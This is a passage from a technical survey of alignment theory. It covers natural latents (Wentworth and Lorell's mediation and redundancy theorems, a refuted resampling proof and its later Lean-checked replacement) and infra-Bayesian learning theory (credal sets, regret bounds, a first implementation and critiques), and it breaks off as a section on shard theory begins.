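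Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but no quantity that can be computed exactly from each height alone explains the correlation. The theorems do not show how often natural latents occur in the world, which is an empirical question.

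### Theorem 1: a mediator determines anything redundant

If a latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ (Theorem 1).

The exact case has a short proof. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

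If the conditions hold only approximately, a little uncertainty about Λ′ remains. Wentworth and Lorell bound this uncertainty with a proof in diagrams, and a reader later proved the same theorem in three steps using standard information theory notation.

1. Someone who knows Λ can reduce their uncertainty about Λ′ by looking at X₁. What they learn is I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ), and what remains is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
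2. The amount learned is at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂), because X₂ already fixes Λ′ except for the uncertainty H(Λ′ | X₂).
3. Adding these up gives H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

If ε_med is the mediation error and neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the remaining uncertainty is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant quantity, since it determines every other redundant quantity. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other.

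### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The mediator Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority result of the first batch.

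The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent once Carol knows the bias. The redundancy error for the first batch is also zero, because she can read that batch's majority off it exactly. The only error comes from guessing the first batch's majority from the second batch. If the second batch had 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. If the second had 500, the first batch's majority could be heads or tails, and Carol's uncertainty is close to one bit.

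With a uniform prior, every number of heads in the second batch from 0 to 1,000 has the same probability, 1/1001. For each number, Wentworth and Lorell's program calculates the chance that the first batch had a majority of heads and converts it into an entropy. The average entropy is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. Each such case contributes up to one bit.

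The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Using the two redundancy errors separately, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, halves the limit to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but useful.

Theorem 1 addresses Soares's complaint about infinite lists because it gives a number for 2,000 flips. Its bounds weaken as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large batches, as Carol does.

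### Theorem 2: guaranteed translation

The two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but Alice doesn't know which one Bob uses. By Theorem 2, she can guarantee that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from Theorem 1, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows it learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold for that choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

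That argument also shows that the guarantee can be weak. If Bob's latent variable is the raw data in X₁, Alice's concept is a function of it only in the sense that someone could calculate the concept from the data. Bob doesn't have to use the concept or have an efficient way to compute it. The encoding problem that Wentworth was working on in 2023 therefore remains. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they say the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

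The objection about coordinates is now reflected in an explicit assumption that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. In the two-particle case, an agent who thinks in positions and one who thinks in centers of mass would not satisfy this assumption.

Neither theorem shows that minds converge on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that they do, which is that a system whose predictions must pass through a narrow channel should favor the smallest mediator, and that one with unreliable inputs should favor redundant quantities. They cite other people's work as evidence of convergence, including the paper by Huh and colleagues, but make no measurements of their own.

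### Tiny mixtures

Theorem 2 allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Before writing the paper, Wentworth and Lorell found that the obvious extension to agents who only roughly agree is false. They called their counterexample "tiny mixtures".

A cable carries a message of a million random bits, with input X₁ and output X₂. Alice is almost certain that the cable works perfectly and that X₂ equals X₁. Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and that X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

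The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is very small compared with the million bits in a message. If the cable works, what they observe is about 2⁵⁰ times more probable under Alice's model than under Bob's, and if it is broken, the ratio reverses.

But their natural latents share no information, even though both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's is the million-bit message, which she can read off either end of the cable. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends are independent.

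If the message has N bits and the other agent's view has probability 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by N bits. The errors stay tiny as long as 2ᴹ is much larger than N, and this still allows N to be arbitrarily many times larger than M. The difference between the latents therefore can't be bounded by a constant times the divergence.

A fair objection is that Alice and Bob don't roughly agree, because they expect completely different outputs from the same input. Wentworth and Lorell conceded that the two distributions are intuitively very different and that KL divergence might be the wrong measure of closeness. Readers said that networks trained on similar data are unlikely to differ in this way. One reader doubted that the result was a defect, arguing that a short paper describing a single decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist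 models the whole brain, so perhaps 50 bits of evidence *should* sometimes lead someone to replace one set of concepts with another.

These replies make the example less alarming, but the theorem is still missing. A person and a neural network never make exactly the same predictions, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover the case that makes it interesting for alignment. Someone would first have to find a closeness condition that real pairs of agents meet and that guarantees their latents are also close.

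Wentworth and Lorell recovered a partial result. Each agent can build one particular natural latent by resampling every observation given the others. With n observed variables, the probabilities that the two agents assign to this latent, given the same observations, differ on average by at most n times the divergence between their predictions. For Alice and Bob, that is about 100 bits instead of a million. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre. It could be very large in practice, because KL divergence adds up over independent observations. Two agents who differ by 0.01 bits on each of a million observations differ by 10,000 bits in total.

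### The theorem that failed

Wentworth and Lorell had been using two versions of the redundancy condition. In the *deterministic* version, described above, each observation determines Λ. The older *stochastic* version requires only that each observation add little information about Λ once the other is known, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) must both be small.

A reader illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether your skin gets goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, looking at your skin adds almost nothing to your estimate of the temperature, but you still don't know the temperature exactly. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The deterministic version would be roughly whether it is warm enough for the mirror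 to fog. Another reader pointed out that this works only if fogging and goose pimples change over at about the same temperature.

Deterministic latents are easier to work with than stochastic ones. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that deterministic latents are approximately unique, whereas stochastic latents can include irrelevant random noise, so two of them need not determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too, which would let them drop the stochastic version. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, then spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves.

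In August 2025 they thought they had solved it. The first step was a theorem, published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), about a latent variable whose two stochastic redundancy errors are each at most ε. Resampling replaces the latent's value with a new one drawn at random, using only what X₂ implies about it. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, because X₁ played no part in choosing it. According to the theorem, its error on the other condition is at most 9ε. The proof had three parts.

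1. Replace the latent variable with an uninformative constant most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for extremely small errors.
2. When two distributions are very close, KL divergence is approximately proportional to the square of an ordinary straight-line distance (the Hellinger distance, which uses the square roots of the probabilities). Replace one with the other.
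3. Get from the starting distribution to the final one in three moves, each no longer than √ε in suitable units. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest ratio they reported was about 4, well below the bound of 9, and they attributed some irregular points on the graph to failures of the search program. They had also found a few cases that broke the bound, which they assumed were rounding errors. In those cases nearly all the probability was on one outcome, where ordinary computer arithmetic is least reliable.

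They immediately used the theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published on August 22, 2025 (∃ means "there exists"). The argument starts with a resampled latent and improves it until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Then any two values of the latent either imply exactly the same probabilities for one of the observations or never occur with the same value of that observation. Merging the values that imply the same probabilities produces a latent that the observation completely determines.

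Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had meant to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell's proof closed it just before they began, so they studied the proof instead to see whether they could improve on the 9. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) estimates that they spent about 20 hours before finding the flaw, then several days checking. They too saw numerical violations first. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code, because they had already worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. When they repeated the calculation with software that can keep as many digits as needed, the violation remained, with a ratio above 10.

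The mistake was in the second part of the proof, which replaces KL divergence with a squared distance. This approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to one for every outcome, but the shrinking in the first part reduces only their difference. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 1% and the other gives it 4%, dividing both by a million makes them nearly equal in absolute terms, but one is still four times the other. The terms that the approximation drops therefore shrink at the same rate as the terms it keeps, so they never become negligible.

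Within days, Harwood, Gillen and Lorell had examples in which the ratio grows without limit, one of which used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. The theorem therefore fails for any constant, and a better approximation could not have saved it. One explanation is the asymmetry of KL divergence. The theorem's assumptions weight each outcome by its original probability, while its conclusion uses the probabilities after resampling, which can make an outcome that was too rare to matter common enough to dominate.

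In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell posted updates as they checked the finding. At first they thought the flaw might not be fatal. By the fourth update they were more than 80% sure that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They considered giving up KL divergence as their measure of error.

Lorell published a replacement on October 31, 2025, about two weeks after the refutation. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

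JS(P ‖ Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

This measure is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality: the square root between two distributions is never more than the sum of the square roots between each of them and a third. The failed proof needed that property and tried to get it from the Hellinger distance. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂, then in Lorell's theorem the resampled latent again satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, and each of its other errors is at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). The theorem therefore also covers mediation, which the failed one did not.

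Replacing KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence has drawbacks. KL divergence has direct meanings in information theory and thermodynamics, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to use both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions can never exceed one bit, so it would hardly distinguish a disagreement of 50 bits from one of a million bits. Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to it.

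### What depended on it

The refutation affected less than the 80% estimate suggests. Theorems 1 and 2 appeared two weeks after the existence proof, but their proofs do not involve resampling, so they were unaffected.

| Result | Used the failed theorem? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, a mediator determines anything redundant | No | Stands |
| Theorem 2, guaranteed translation | No | Stands |
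| Tiny mixtures, and the partial bound of n times the divergence | No | Stands |
| Every stochastic latent has a comparable deterministic one | Yes | Proof withdrawn in 2025, new proof in August 2026 |
| Resampling conserves redundancy, in KL divergence | It was the failed theorem | False |

The failure weakened the case for the paper's definitions. In a version from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had asked only whether one agent could faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's. They rewrote the paper for deterministic latents after the existence proof seemed to show that this would lose no generality. The theorems were still true after that proof failed, but nobody knew whether they covered every case the older definition did.

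### The conjecture in 2026

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the conjecture, and by January 2026 they believed it but could not prove it. They compared the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one for many small distributions. When each observation had two possible values, the deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. With three possible values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They had a nearly complete proof for the special case where both observations are fair coin flips.

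One of their ideas for a general proof used three deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has total error I(X₁; X₂), a copy of X₁ has error H(X₁ | X₂), and a copy of X₂ has error H(X₂ | X₁). The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these three. A reader ruled this out with two strings of bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but each of the three deterministic latents has an error of half a string's length in bits.

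Lorell has now proved the conjecture with the help of language models. The notice at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* links to the new proof from August 11, 2026, which is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Someone who had written the same conjecture in Lean before the announcement confirmed that the proof settles that version too.

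A constant of 1,771 is enough to show the two definitions are connected, but it is too large to be useful. If a stochastic latent has a total error of one thousandth of a bit, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 1.8 bits. Other people have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about a tenth of a bit. The smallest constant that works is at least 1.948, slightly more than the searches had suggested. Lorell considers the proof unfit for human readers, so there is no short explanation yet of why the result is true.

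The conjecture becomes false if it is strengthened to require a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has only slightly worse redundancy. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip, X₂ is a noisy copy of it, and the stochastic latent reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well as this one has at least 100 times its redundancy error, and the ratio grows without limit as the chance of revealing X₁ approaches zero. The proved theorem is consistent with this example because it limits only the sum of the errors, and allowing a slightly larger mediation error can make the redundancy error much smaller.

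One contributor who worked on extending the result enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem was especially important for the natural abstractions agenda. That doubt seems right, because the theorem justifies a choice of definition but doesn't help determine whether a neural network's concepts satisfy either one.

### Has anyone measured a natural latent?

No one appears to have published a calculation of natural latents in a trained network. The closest thing is a check that Wentworth and Lorell ran on an artificial system of normally distributed variables whose correct latent they already knew. They constructed a second latent by resampling, without using the known one, and compared the two. The known latent had a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. The constructed latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The constructed latent was therefore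 about as good as the known one, but a redundancy error of more than two bits means that a single variable in this system left much of the latent undetermined.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching real data for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. Each variable is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two. Wentworth and Lorell proposed next computing the deterministic quantity that the three have in common.

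A similar calculation for a network would be much harder than Carol's, which covers only about a million combinations of heads. An experimenter might take the left and right halves of a photograph as X₁ and X₂, and a feature inside an image model as Λ. Estimating the errors would mean averaging over an enormous number of possible images, using a model of photographs that is only approximate. The experimenter would also have to decide in advance how small an error counts as success, since almost nothing satisfies the conditions exactly.

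Such an experiment could provide evidence against the theory, which the theorems cannot do. If the features that people recognize as "dog" or "tree" had large errors for every sensible way of dividing the photographs, those concepts would not be natural latents, and Theorem 2 would give no reason to expect them to translate.

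## Infra-Bayesianism: a theory that began with proofs

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems compare agents that already make good predictions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel asked how an agent should learn and act when every complete description of the world it can consider is wrong. They published their answer in 2020 as a series of forum posts full of definitions and proofs, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel posted under the name Diffractor. Kosoy and her coauthors have added theorems as recently as October 2026, but no program implemented the theory until May of that year.

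### A world larger than the learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how its environment might behave, and gives each a probability. As evidence comes in, it shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the evidence best. The usual guarantees for this method assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is on the list. But Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that no learner can list every possible environment. Appel and Kosoy argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that even a list containing an exact description of physical law would be far too long to use, because the physical world is far more complex than any computation the agent can do.

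A learner whose list of hypotheses omits the true one can become confident of a false one. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, but the coin is fair. Getting heads half the time fits the 70% hypothesis better than the 20% one, so after a thousand flips the learner is practically certain of 70% and will keep losing money by betting on heads at those odds.

Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Bob uses that strategy, Alice's assumption is false. An environment might also predict what the learner will do and reward or punish it in advance, a case Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021).

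The standard alternative assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed set. For tasks much more complicated than sorting examples into categories, such guarantees tend to require impossible amounts of data or computing time.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. It can fix some facts about the environment and leave the rest open, without giving probabilities to the open part. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.) The agent judges each action a by the lowest expected reward r that any distribution P in the set K allows, and picks the action for which this is highest:

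a* = argmaxₐ min_{P ∈ K} E_P[r(a)].

Kosoy's (2024) master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportions. One bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red, and another pays $100 if it is black. Suppose an agent may buy one of these bets for $45, or neither.

A Bayesian has to give red some probability q, so the red bet is worth 100q dollars and the black bet is worth 100(1 − q) dollars. These values add up to $100, so at least one bet is worth $50 or more, and a Bayesian will buy it whatever its prior. A worst-case agent might instead have a credal set that contains every probability of red from 40% to 60%. Either color could then have a probability of only 40%, so the agent values each bet at $40 and buys neither.

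Many people behave like the second agent. They value a bet on this urn less than the same bet on an urn they know holds 50 balls of each color, which no prior can explain. The worst-case agent would still pay $90 for a pair of bets, one on each color, because the pair pays $100 whichever color is drawn.

### The update rule

Learning is harder to define for a set of distributions than for a single one. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon a good plan for no reason.

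Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, of which an unknown number k are black and the rest yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, and wins $90 if it correctly guesses red or black. Judged before the draw, a plan to guess black wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever k is, so its expected payoff is $60. A plan to guess red wins on 90 − k balls, which could be as few as 30, so its worst-case expected payoff is $30. The agent plans to guess black because that plan has the better worst case.

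The ball turns out not to be yellow. After applying Bayes' rule to each distribution, the agent considers it possible that no balls are black, so guessing black is worth $0 in the worst case. Guessing red is still worth $30. The agent switches to red, although it knew beforehand that it might learn this.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by remembering what the agent would have won in the cases it can now rule out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state it for pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of reward. A pair values a reward function f at λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes as follows:

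(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 in cases that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and g is the reward in each case. The first part keeps only the cases that fit, and the second adds the expected reward from the others to b. A final step rescales every pair in the same way, which doesn't affect the choice.

In the example, λ starts at 1 and b at 0. After the news, b is 60 − k dollars, the expected winnings from yellow. Guessing black is now worth k + (60 − k) = $60, while guessing red is worth 30 + (60 − k), or $30 at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan of guessing black.

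Strangely, the agent's choice, unlike a Bayesian's, depends on what it would have won in a situation that it knows did not happen. If yellow had paid nothing, b would be zero, and the agent would guess red after the same news about the same urn.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main published results since 2024 are about *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis gives each arm x a credal set H(x) of possible outcome distributions. In every round the learner picks an arm, and then an imaginary adversary, representing everything the hypothesis leaves open, picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.

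A *regret bound* limits how much reward the learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Over N rounds with rewards r₁ to r_N, the regret is

N · V* − E[r₁ + … + r_N], where V* = maxₓ min_{P ∈ H(x)} E_P[r],

and the bound must hold against the least favorable adversary. V* is the average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. This is a lower standard than the best arm in hindsight, and accepting it is what makes the theorems possible.

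One of Kosoy's examples is a traffic controller that sets the lights in a small town. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and the average total number of these trips is fixed but unknown. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A complete hypothesis would have to model all of that, but an incomplete one needs only the average total and the average traffic on a third road that crosses the roads to the beach and the cinema. The controller can learn those two numbers and choose the light settings that work best under the worst possible split.

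For problems of this kind, Kosoy proves that an algorithm called IUCB has a regret of at most

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C).

The Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Total regret grows with √N, so playing 100 times as many rounds produces only about 10 times as much regret, and the average regret per round falls toward zero. D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown quantities. D_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. C is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and R measures how large the hypotheses are when written as vectors.

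The average outcomes that satisfy a hypothesis's equations form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, which cuts through the region of possible outcomes. S is the sine of the smallest angle at which this surface meets the region's edge. If that angle is very small, a tiny error in estimating the hypothesis can greatly change which outcomes the learner thinks are possible. S is then close to zero, and the bound becomes useless.

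IUCB evaluates each hypothesis by the reward it guarantees in the worst case. Among the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, it optimistically selects the one with the highest guarantee and plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the learner receives the guaranteed reward, it has lost nothing. If it doesn't, the average outcome shows that the hypothesis was wrong, and the algorithm discards it along with others like it.

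Appel and Kosoy extended this to a much wider range of hypotheses. For T rounds, their general bound is

regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ.

The coefficient dec_ε measures how much reward a learner can lose per round while its observations barely distinguish between its current beliefs and the truth. ε shrinks as the learner's forecasts improve, α limits how far those forecasts overestimate the reward, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. The forecasts come from an imitation of a prediction market, in which each hypothesis bets against the learner's forecast and one extra bettor profits whenever the forecast overestimates the reward. Because the algorithm sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep winning, and the forecasts can't stay wrong in any way that a bettor could exploit.

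Kosoy's thesis does not analyze IUCB's running time. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm for repeated episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one could achieve the same √T growth in regret. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case of the bandit problem that has a fast algorithm. Their simpler version plays each arm for a fixed block of n rounds. The average outcome of a block is off by about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the regret over T rounds, and each of the few blocks in which the learner discovers an error adds about n. The best balance is n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A better version checks after every round whether the arm is falling short and ends the block early if it is, which reduces the regret to about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to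 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

| Result | Growth of regret | What it assumes | Fast algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | √N | Hypotheses restrict only average outcomes, through linear equations, and depend linearly on finitely many parameters. Reward is convex and changes gradually with the outcome. | Not addressed |
| Appel and Kosoy, bandits | √T | Similar linear hypotheses, with finitely many actions and observations | Not addressed |
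| Appel and Kosoy, repeated episodes | √T | Finitely many states and actions, a fresh start after each episode, and limited reward per episode | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | √T | Arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and the reward and all constraints are linear | Yes |

The assumptions exclude some natural hypotheses. For example, Kosoy's theorem does not directly cover "this arm pays at least 40 cents on average", because that is an inequality, and she found that simple problems of that kind often have poor regret bounds. Kosoy and Pathak's result also depends on the shape of the outcome set. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no fast solution. The simplex is an ordinary case, because it is the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes.

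The theory also still assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the learner's incomplete hypotheses has to be true. If the average number of trips in the town slowly drifts, the traffic controller's hypotheses are all false and its guarantee no longer holds. One can always add the hypothesis that anything might happen, which is certain to be true but guarantees very little reward.

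### From the theorems to alignment

Kosoy and Pathak present their paper as a small step toward solving alignment, arguing that AI systems will have to learn in a world they can't fully describe. The theorems show that learning from incomplete hypotheses is possible, at least in simple problems, but several further steps are unproved.

None of the bounds in the table covers mistakes that can't be undone, which include the disasters that alignment researchers worry about. In a bandit problem every round offers the same arms, and in the episodic version the damage ends with the episode, so a learner can try a bad option and move on.

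The theorems also leave open how to get the agent to want the right things. They all give the learner a correct reward function at the start, but specifying what people want is a large part of the alignment problem. Kosoy's main proposal for doing this is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory from 2021 in which an agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, including which computations are running in it. The theory includes a definition of an agent, which might one day allow an AI system to identify its user in the physical world and work out what that user is trying to achieve. The forum's *infra bayesianism* page lists an August 2022 proposal to test this definition, but no results appear to have been published. In work on the foundations, researchers in a mentoring program tried several ways to build a formal logic from Kosoy's ideas and concluded in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*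 that none worked.

The last step is to connect the theory to real AI systems, which are trained neural networks rather than copies of IUCB. The theorems yield no predictions about a trained network without the added claim that training produces something close to an infra-Bayesian agent. Someone who makes that claim might predict, for instance, that a language model would turn down both $45 bets on the Ellsberg urn. Even if the model did turn them down, this would be weak evidence, because people often dislike such bets too and the model might have learned this from human writing.

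### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The team of 15 did not include Kosoy or Appel. Paul Rapoport mentored the team, and the Center on Long-Term Risk had supported his earlier work on infra-Bayesian agents.

They first confirmed that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian when its credal set contains only one distribution. They then gave it a choice of two arms. One arm's chance of paying out could vary unpredictably between 30% and 70%, and the other's between 40% and 80%. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout. This is correct but not very impressive, since a Bayesian who considered all the allowed values equally likely would do the same.

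They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. They had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test used two arms that gave a reward 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the more rewarding arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table shows the results for greedy agents, which always choose the arm that currently looks best.

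| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperformed only a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and its caution increased its regret in mostly safe worlds. The comparison also somewhat favored it. The reported regrets imply that the trapped arm caused a catastrophe about once in 100 pulls. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid the trapped arm if it put the probability of a risky world above about 4%. The prior that failed put that probability at 1%, so a moderately cautious Bayesian would probably have avoided the arm.

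The program doesn't test the regret bounds. It doesn't use Kosoy's algorithms, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the theorems give growth with the square root. It also has no memory of a changing environment, so it can't plan several steps ahead. It does show that someone outside the original pair could turn the definitions into working code.

### Matolcsi's review and Kosoy's answers

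In 2023 David Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of the theory after studying it for several months in a program where Kosoy was his mentor. He complained that the theory was hard, that few people could check it, that infra-Bayesian physicalism had a troubling feature, and that the theory was only weakly connected to real AI systems.

Matolcsi did not claim to understand the theory in full detail. He reported that, according to Kosoy, only about three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. Most of them are presumably the two people who wrote it, which leaves almost nobody else to find their mistakes. Habryka had a similar difficulty when he was deciding whether to fund Kosoy.

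Kosoy and Appel have largely conceded that the theory is difficult. In March 2022 there was already a job advertisement for someone to help communicate it. A notice on the original introduction now says that the sequence uses obsolete notation and is no longer recommended for beginners. It directs beginners to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which starts with ordinary learning theory and generalizes it step by step.

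The newer papers best address the worry about checking. They use the standard vocabulary of bandit theory, so a specialist can follow them without reading the forum posts. Kosoy wrote up the 2024 results as a thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the paper with Appel appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025. But the same isn't true of the older and more ambitious material, including physicalism, which contains most of the connection to alignment.

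The *monotonicity problem* limits what a physicalist agent can want. The agent's preferences depend on which computations the universe runs, and the mathematics requires that running an additional computation never makes things worse. Such an agent can want happy minds to exist, but it can't want to prevent a suffering mind from existing if nothing better would take its place. Most people do want that, so the agent could not fully represent human values. Kosoy has sketched a version of the theory without this requirement, which, if it holds up, would show that the problem is specific to one formulation.

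Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree about the theory's practical relevance. Kosoy regards infra-Bayesianism as an ideal that powerful agents would approximate, much as economists treat people as approximately rational, and she expects understanding the ideal to give useful insights into real systems. Matolcsi was doubtful. He could easily imagine that the first AI systems capable of ending the world would not be very coherent, in which case a theory of ideal agents might describe them poorly. Neither had evidence from a trained network.

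### Why Kosoy puts theory first

Kosoy favors mathematics over experiment because the systems she worries about would be more capable than any that researchers can safely test, and a method that works on weak systems might fail on strong ones. A theorem applies to every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built yet.

This is a good reason to want theorems, but someone still has to show that a particular system satisfies their assumptions. Engineers could design a system to satisfy them, though Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that a provably efficient design would have to be very restricted. Alternatively, someone could show that ordinary training produces a system that comes close enough, but that would require a much better theory of deep learning than anyone has. Kosoy has written that a pretty good theory within a decade is more likely than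 not.

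## Shard theory: verbal claims and neural network experiments

Kosoy has theorems about ideal learners but no results about trained neural networks. Alex Turner had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, but the shard theory he and Quintin Pope presented in 2022 has none, and it lacks a precise definition of "shard". Its proponents did, however, examine the internals of a trained network to look for shards, and they wrote down some of their expectations first.

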